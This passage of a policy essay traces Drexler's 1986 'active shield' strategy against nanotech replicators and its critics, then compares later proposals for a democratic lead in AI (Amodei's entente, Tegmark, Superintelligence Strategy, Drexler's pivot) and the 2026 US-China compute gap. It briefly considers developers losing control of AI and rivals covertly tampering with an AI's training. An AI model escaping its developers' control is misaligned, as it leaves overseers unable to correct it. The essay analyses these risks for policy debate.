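Drexler admits that nobody can yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. He argues mostly by analogy that defence can succeed. Cells resist viruses, immune systems resist bacteria and police forces resist criminals. In each case the two sides use similar methods, and the defenders are on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. Molecular machines have defended living things against molecular replicators for a billion years, and he sees no reason assemblers should permanently favour the attacker.

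The analogy with immune systems supports a weaker conclusion than Drexler needs. Immune systems often fail, as he acknowledges, but life continues because there are many organisms, and even a disease that kills most of a species can leave survivors to rebuild it. There is only one biosphere, so its shield would have to work every time. Natural defences also tend to do badly against unfamiliar attackers. Smallpox had circulated in Europe for centuries, but it devastated the peoples of the Americas, who had not been exposed to it until Europeans arrived. Drexler's contests would give the shields practice, but only against attackers that someone had already imagined.

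Whether a shield works also depends on the strength of the attack. Drexler's tests are meant to produce a shield that can handle "a fistful of loose replicators". That is enough only if the leader has already kept hostile states from catching up. By Drexler's arithmetic, a hostile state with automated engineers as fast as the leader's would gain more than 2,700 years of design work every day.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculates how long microscopic machines would take to kill a person by drilling through tissue until they had destroyed a tenth of the body. The killing time in his model falls with the square of the machines' total mass, so a milligram would take about 60 years, while about 40 grams could kill in one second. A shield that reliably caught milligram quantities might therefore do little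 against a state that could deliver kilograms.

### Could the shield become the threat?

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reread *Engines of Creation* in 1999 and found some of its safeguards naive. In his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that a shield against replicators would itself be extremely dangerous. He thought that "nothing could prevent" a shield from attacking the biosphere, much as the body's defences attack its own tissue in an autoimmune disease.

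Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he thought engineers tended to overestimate their ability to design things. He also quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so. Clarke expected the same technology to produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

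Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States abandoned unilaterally before the 1972 convention banning them. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, the kind of cheating Drexler feared.

Joy's warning about shields is more persuasive than his claim that nothing could prevent the fault. He does not show that every design would have it, and the danger depends greatly on whether the shield can copy itself. Freitas preferred defenders that factories would make in advance and that could not copy themselves. A faulty one could do some harm but could not multiply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, thought that a shield would eventually need to replicate to keep up with more sophisticated attackers. He accepted that it might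 attack the world it was defending, but called this "not a compelling reason" to do without one. If he is right about replication, Joy's objection becomes much harder to answer. Such a shield would also break the Foresight Institute's rule against artificial replicators that can copy themselves in nature.

### How much warning would there be?

Freitas was more optimistic than Joy, largely because he thought the heat from runaway replicators would make them detectable. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and started in enough places at once, they could in theory consume the biosphere in about two hours. But he assumed that making each kilogram of new machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect.

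He also thought that defenders would have several advantages while an attacker was still multiplying. They could prepare large stocks of machines beforehand, and those machines would not have to spend effort on copying themselves or hiding. It also usually takes fewer resources to disable a complicated machine than to build one. Freitas expresses part of this as a formula. To hold a population of replicators steady, the defenders need a total mass of at least

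M(defenders) = (time to find and disable one replicator ÷ time for it to copy itself) × M(replicators).

If a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and a defender can find and disable one in 10 seconds, the defenders need only 1 percent of the replicators' mass. They need ten times the replicators' mass if the search takes 10,000 seconds, but Freitas expected the search to be short.

One of Freitas's examples is a cloud of airborne replicators that use sunlight and carbon dioxide to multiply until they darken the sky. They would block 1 percent of the sunlight after about 1.85 days, and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. Growth would then slow sharply, because the machines would shade one another. Freitas calculates that defenders could launch an 88-kilogram load of machines from each of a million sites, and that together these machines could sweep the whole atmosphere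 with an extremely fine net in about 24 hours. The defensive machines would not need to replicate, but the loads would have to be in place before the attack.

The programmer Hal Finney challenged this optimism within weeks of the paper's appearance. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but thought they did not support the conclusion. The 20-month figure applies to replicators designed to avoid detection, and he found it absurd that they could eat most of the biosphere unnoticed. He also thought the assumed heat was too high. Plants release only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, by Freitas's own figures, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory.

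The table gives the length of the final stage, calculated from Freitas's equations. In this stage, heat limits the replicators' growth. The figures assume that the replicators raise the Earth's average temperature to 27°C.

| Heat released per kilogram of new machines | Length of the final stage |
|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | about 7 months |
| 10 megajoules | about 3 weeks |
| 1 megajoule | about 2 days |
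| 0.1 megajoules | about 6 hours |

Finney also objected that detecting replicators does not stop them. Freitas had described a surveillance system that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, using about 10^21 microscopic machines with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had set it against replicators less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build it, simpler replicators might have destroyed the world many times over. Freitas's system therefore does not remove the period of exposure that Drexler began with. Freitas's policy proposals would help somewhat in the meantime. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots,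 and long-term research on defences.

Joy was not persuaded, and in late 2000 he called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas and Merkle answered that blocking research on defences would leave the first attacker unopposed. They also quoted Joy's 2003 remark that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", which is fairly close to Drexler's reason for wanting a lead.

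By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines, and that governments should prohibit dangerous ones. They thought other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, so they saw the danger as mainly a matter of military competition and arms control. In 1986 Drexler had thought that traditional arms control could not cope with nanotechnology.

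## Later proposals for a democratic lead in AI

Drexler's strategy covered AI as well as nanotechnology. In chapter 12 he weighs each option for assemblers and advanced AI together, and he expected much of the leading force's advantage to come from automated engineers. Forty years later nobody has an assembler, but AI does much of the engineering at the companies that build it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for the products of Anthropic, an American AI company, by January 2026. People who want the democracies to lead now focus mainly on AI.

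### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom often appear in this debate. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

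A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A country could have that advantage and decline to use it, and countries could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them had it. Drexler's leading force is the first developer of assemblers, whatever it does next. He expected it to have something like a decisive strategic advantage for a while, but he wanted it to leave other governments in control of their own territory. Even so, a leader that reliably stopped every rival from catching up would have much of a singleton's power.

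Drexler's influence on Bostrom is documented, since Bostrom cites *Engines of Creation* when he writes that a singleton could plausibly form after one agency gained a "decisive lead" in AI or molecular nanotechnology. He adds that the agency could use its lead to keep others from catching up, as Drexler had predicted.

Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races and other coordination failures. His main worry was that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." When an ordinary state fails, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Drexler's domestic safeguards would have to work without pressure from other states.

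### The entente strategy

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.

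The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and they would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

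This strategy resembles Drexler's combination of strength and reassurance, but no influence is documented. Amodei credits it to a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper and does not cite Drexler when he sets it out. The closest link is Bill Joy's essay, which criticizes Drexler's shields. Amodei read it when it appeared and quotes it in his 2026 essay, though he thinks Joy was too pessimistic.

Amodei offers rivals less security than Drexler, who wanted to avoid threatening any government's control at home. Amodei hopes that AI will bring uncensored information to people in autocracies and help dissidents undermine their rulers. He also looks forward to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. An autocrat who read this would have good reason to think that accepting the bargain meant losing power later.

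Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) restated the goal as allied "predominance in powerful AI". He wanted to deny autocracies chips for a few years, giving the democracies a "buffer" that would let them build AI more carefully while staying ahead. Drexler had wanted a comfortable lead for the same reason. Like Drexler, Amodei rejected a halt because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped.

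His limits on the leader are more specific than Drexler's. He would bar democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. He also wants the public to watch AI companies closely. He accepts that citizens of democracies are threatened by the loss of their economic leverage, and writes that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working if the economy no longer needs most people. In 1986 Drexler applied that worry mainly to oppressive states.

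Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lead China in AI, and its *2028* (2026) argues that they could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. They would have to enforce chip controls more tightly and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with China on AI safety to go better if the United States is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from policies that hold back its competitors, so its estimates need checking against other people's.

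### A race that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) replied to Amodei within the month in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the entente strategy a "suicide race". He argued that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either finishes, because people are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it. He also thought a Western push would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He thought each government should, for its own sake, allow only "tool AI" that people can control.

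Drexler's 1986 strategy faced less of this problem, because a sealed lab could contain unintelligent replicators. Developers who build an AI system more capable than themselves also have to worry about the system itself.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the first builder is to lose control of its AI. If the chance is 90 percent, who wins matters in only one case in ten, but if it is 5 percent, who wins matters in nineteen cases out of twenty, and a permanent dictatorship may be the greater danger. Amodei in effect answers Tegmark that a lead makes losing control less likely, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

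That works only if the leader slows down. A lead over China would not by itself slow the race among American companies, which Amodei wants to manage through industry standards and regulation. But he says that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, and that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. His account gives little reason to expect that the democracies would use their lead to proceed more carefully.

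The effect on China is harder to judge. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another. Gubrud had raised the same problem about assemblers. But Anthropic points out that China launched major programmes to build its own chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. An entente might still make China increase those efforts.

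### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would try to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They were responding mainly to a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

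If such a project succeeded, China's survival would depend on American goodwill. If the Americans lost control of their AI, everyone's survival would be in danger. China would have a reason to intervene in either case. It could start with spying, then secretly tamper with the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave them vulnerable to hackers and insiders. The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

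*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts some kinds of lead. It favours American chip factories, military AI and tighter controls on chip exports, but opposes a "strategic monopoly", which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Amodei's coalition might look like an attempt to gain such a monopoly. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which might locate submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He gives this as a reason not to let an autocracy lead, but a Chinese planner could use it as a reason to strike American data centres early.

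Sabotage may also be less reliable than claimed. A rival would have to know when a project had become dangerous, and AI may improve in steps too small to trigger an attack. The work could be spread across many commercial data centres. A successful attack might delay the project by only a few months, at the risk of war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so. Their argument shows more clearly that a bid for monopoly would be dangerous than that it would fail.

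They suggest that countries keep the standoff stable by agreeing to leave data centres vulnerable rather than fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also think attackers have the advantage in biotechnology and in attacks on infrastructure, and they cite the Strategic Defense Initiative as a failed attempt at defence. Drexler, by contrast, still puts his hopes in defence.

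### Drexler's position since 2024

Drexler now thinks no country can rely on winning an AI race. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he gives several reasons why the outcome will remain uncertain. Researchers keep finding new methods, some of them in secret, and AI that helps with AI research makes sudden jumps more likely. Governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. Weapons also often perform unexpectedly in war.

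He accepts that one side might eventually get far enough ahead to dominate the other, but he thinks that would be the most dangerous moment. The losing side might see an existential threat and strike first, perhaps with a high-altitude nuclear explosion that destroyed data centres without directly killing people. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) advises anyone whose strategy requires "subjugating a nuclear superpower" to look for a safer one.

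His alternative is a late "pivot". Governments would keep competing for now, because he considers it unrealistic to ask them to stop, but they would also plan for a joint change of course. Once the risks were obvious and AI could design and build complex systems quickly, rivals would deploy defensive systems together. They would verify one another's weapons through "structured transparency", which reveals what a system can and cannot do while protecting other secrets. He drew much the same distinction between what to reveal and what to protect for active shields in 1986.

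Drexler also argues that AI need not favour attackers. He says AI-run industry could make defences vastly outnumber the weapons they face, and verification would then stop anyone from building enough new weapons to restore the balance. In his view, people who think AI favours attackers usually assume that both sides deploy forces of similar size.

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) illustrates the choice with a table of payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble written as "±100?". Drexler says that informed, rational states with mutual confidence would cooperate, but the payoffs alone do not support this. If the gamble is worth zero on average, each side does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

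Verification could change the result. Suppose the victim detects cheating in time with probability *d*, and both sides then return to the gamble worth zero. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *d*) on average, which is less than 95 if *d* is above 5 percent. By Drexler's figures, even poor inspection would be enough to deter cheating. But he admits that his figures may understate "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government valued victory at 200, inspectors would need to catch cheating more than half the time.

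Drexler recommends pressuring a reluctant rival to cooperate. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats, which promise a punishment, and warnings, which describe what will happen anyway. A government could warn its rival that an unrestrained race endangers them both. Drexler thinks this warning is more believable and less provocative than a threat, and that some officials on the other side will already agree with it.

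| | Drexler in 1986 | Amodei, 2024–2026 | Drexler, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The cooperating democracies | A coalition of democracies | No side can count on leading |
| Size and length of the lead | Comfortable enough for caution until shields work | Clear, even if temporary | Competition continues until a joint pivot |
| What the lead is for | Building active shields | Military superiority and time to build AI carefully | Competitive investment becomes the basis for shared defences |
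| What rivals get | An invitation to take part, and control of their own territory | A share of AI's benefits if they stop competing | Security, autonomy and a share of the wealth |
| What restrains the leader | Law, a free press and foreign inspection of shields | Limits on surveillance and propaganda, and wider oversight | Verification by rivals, who have defences of their own |

Drexler still favours defences that do not threaten anyone, and he still expects automated engineering to make them possible. He also still thinks that nobody can simply stop the technology. His call to prepare plans before the tools exist is like the design-ahead he described in 1986. However, his 1986 strategy had the democracies build the shields, with or without Soviet help. He now thinks rivals must provide security together, because a country close to winning might provoke the attack it feared. He is also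 much more hopeful about verification, which he had considered nearly impossible for a worldwide ban.

None of the three essays mentions *Engines of Creation* or explains the change. Drexler's newer argument answers one of the main objections to the old one, that a rival would have reason to attack while the leader was still building its defences, but the dangerous period remains. He predicts that secure software will come first, then verification, then vast productive capacity, and finally large-scale defences. Someone could therefore use the factories to make new weapons before the defences were ready, and the plan depends on rivals agreeing to pivot before anyone does so.

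### The American lead in late 2026

The United States has a very large lead over China in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. From the cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the campus had the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

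Broader figures show the same pattern as the comparison of two sites, which cannot by itself measure two countries. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025.

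These figures understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, because those companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei campus, or nearly one Colossus 2. The forecast may already be out of date. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reported that in November Washington and the American AI companies had moved to block chip smuggling, overseas rental and distillation all at once.

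The lead in models is much smaller. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's best models were behind "by several months or more", and Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May. By late November Parekh put the gap at nine months, up from between three and six. This is still less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

Anthropic attributes the difference between the two leads mostly to smuggling, rental and distillation. Drexler emphasises that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that AI needs, which weakens any strategy based on controlling chips. Anthropic responds to such arguments by saying that finding better algorithms also takes a great deal of computing power. If Anthropic is right and the United States enforces the November measures, they should widen the gap in models over the next year or two.

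The significance of a nine-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up tenfold. A country that reached that point nine months before its rival would, in those months, make progress that would have taken seven and a half years at the old rate. Without such a speed-up, nine months is an ordinary technical lead and far from decisive.

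A democratic lead still has many supporters besides Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed a "free-world" coalition for computing power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, but combines this with work on verification and diplomacy. The US government has restricted chip exports to China under three successive administrations. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

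Much of this supports an American lead more than a democratic one. The Trump administration's AI plan promotes exports of American technology. Anthropic says that democracies must lead, but in its hopeful scenario for 2028 every leading AI laboratory is in the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could bargain over the essential chips and machinery they supply, but they would still have no frontier models of their own and would depend largely on American laws and elections to restrain the United States.
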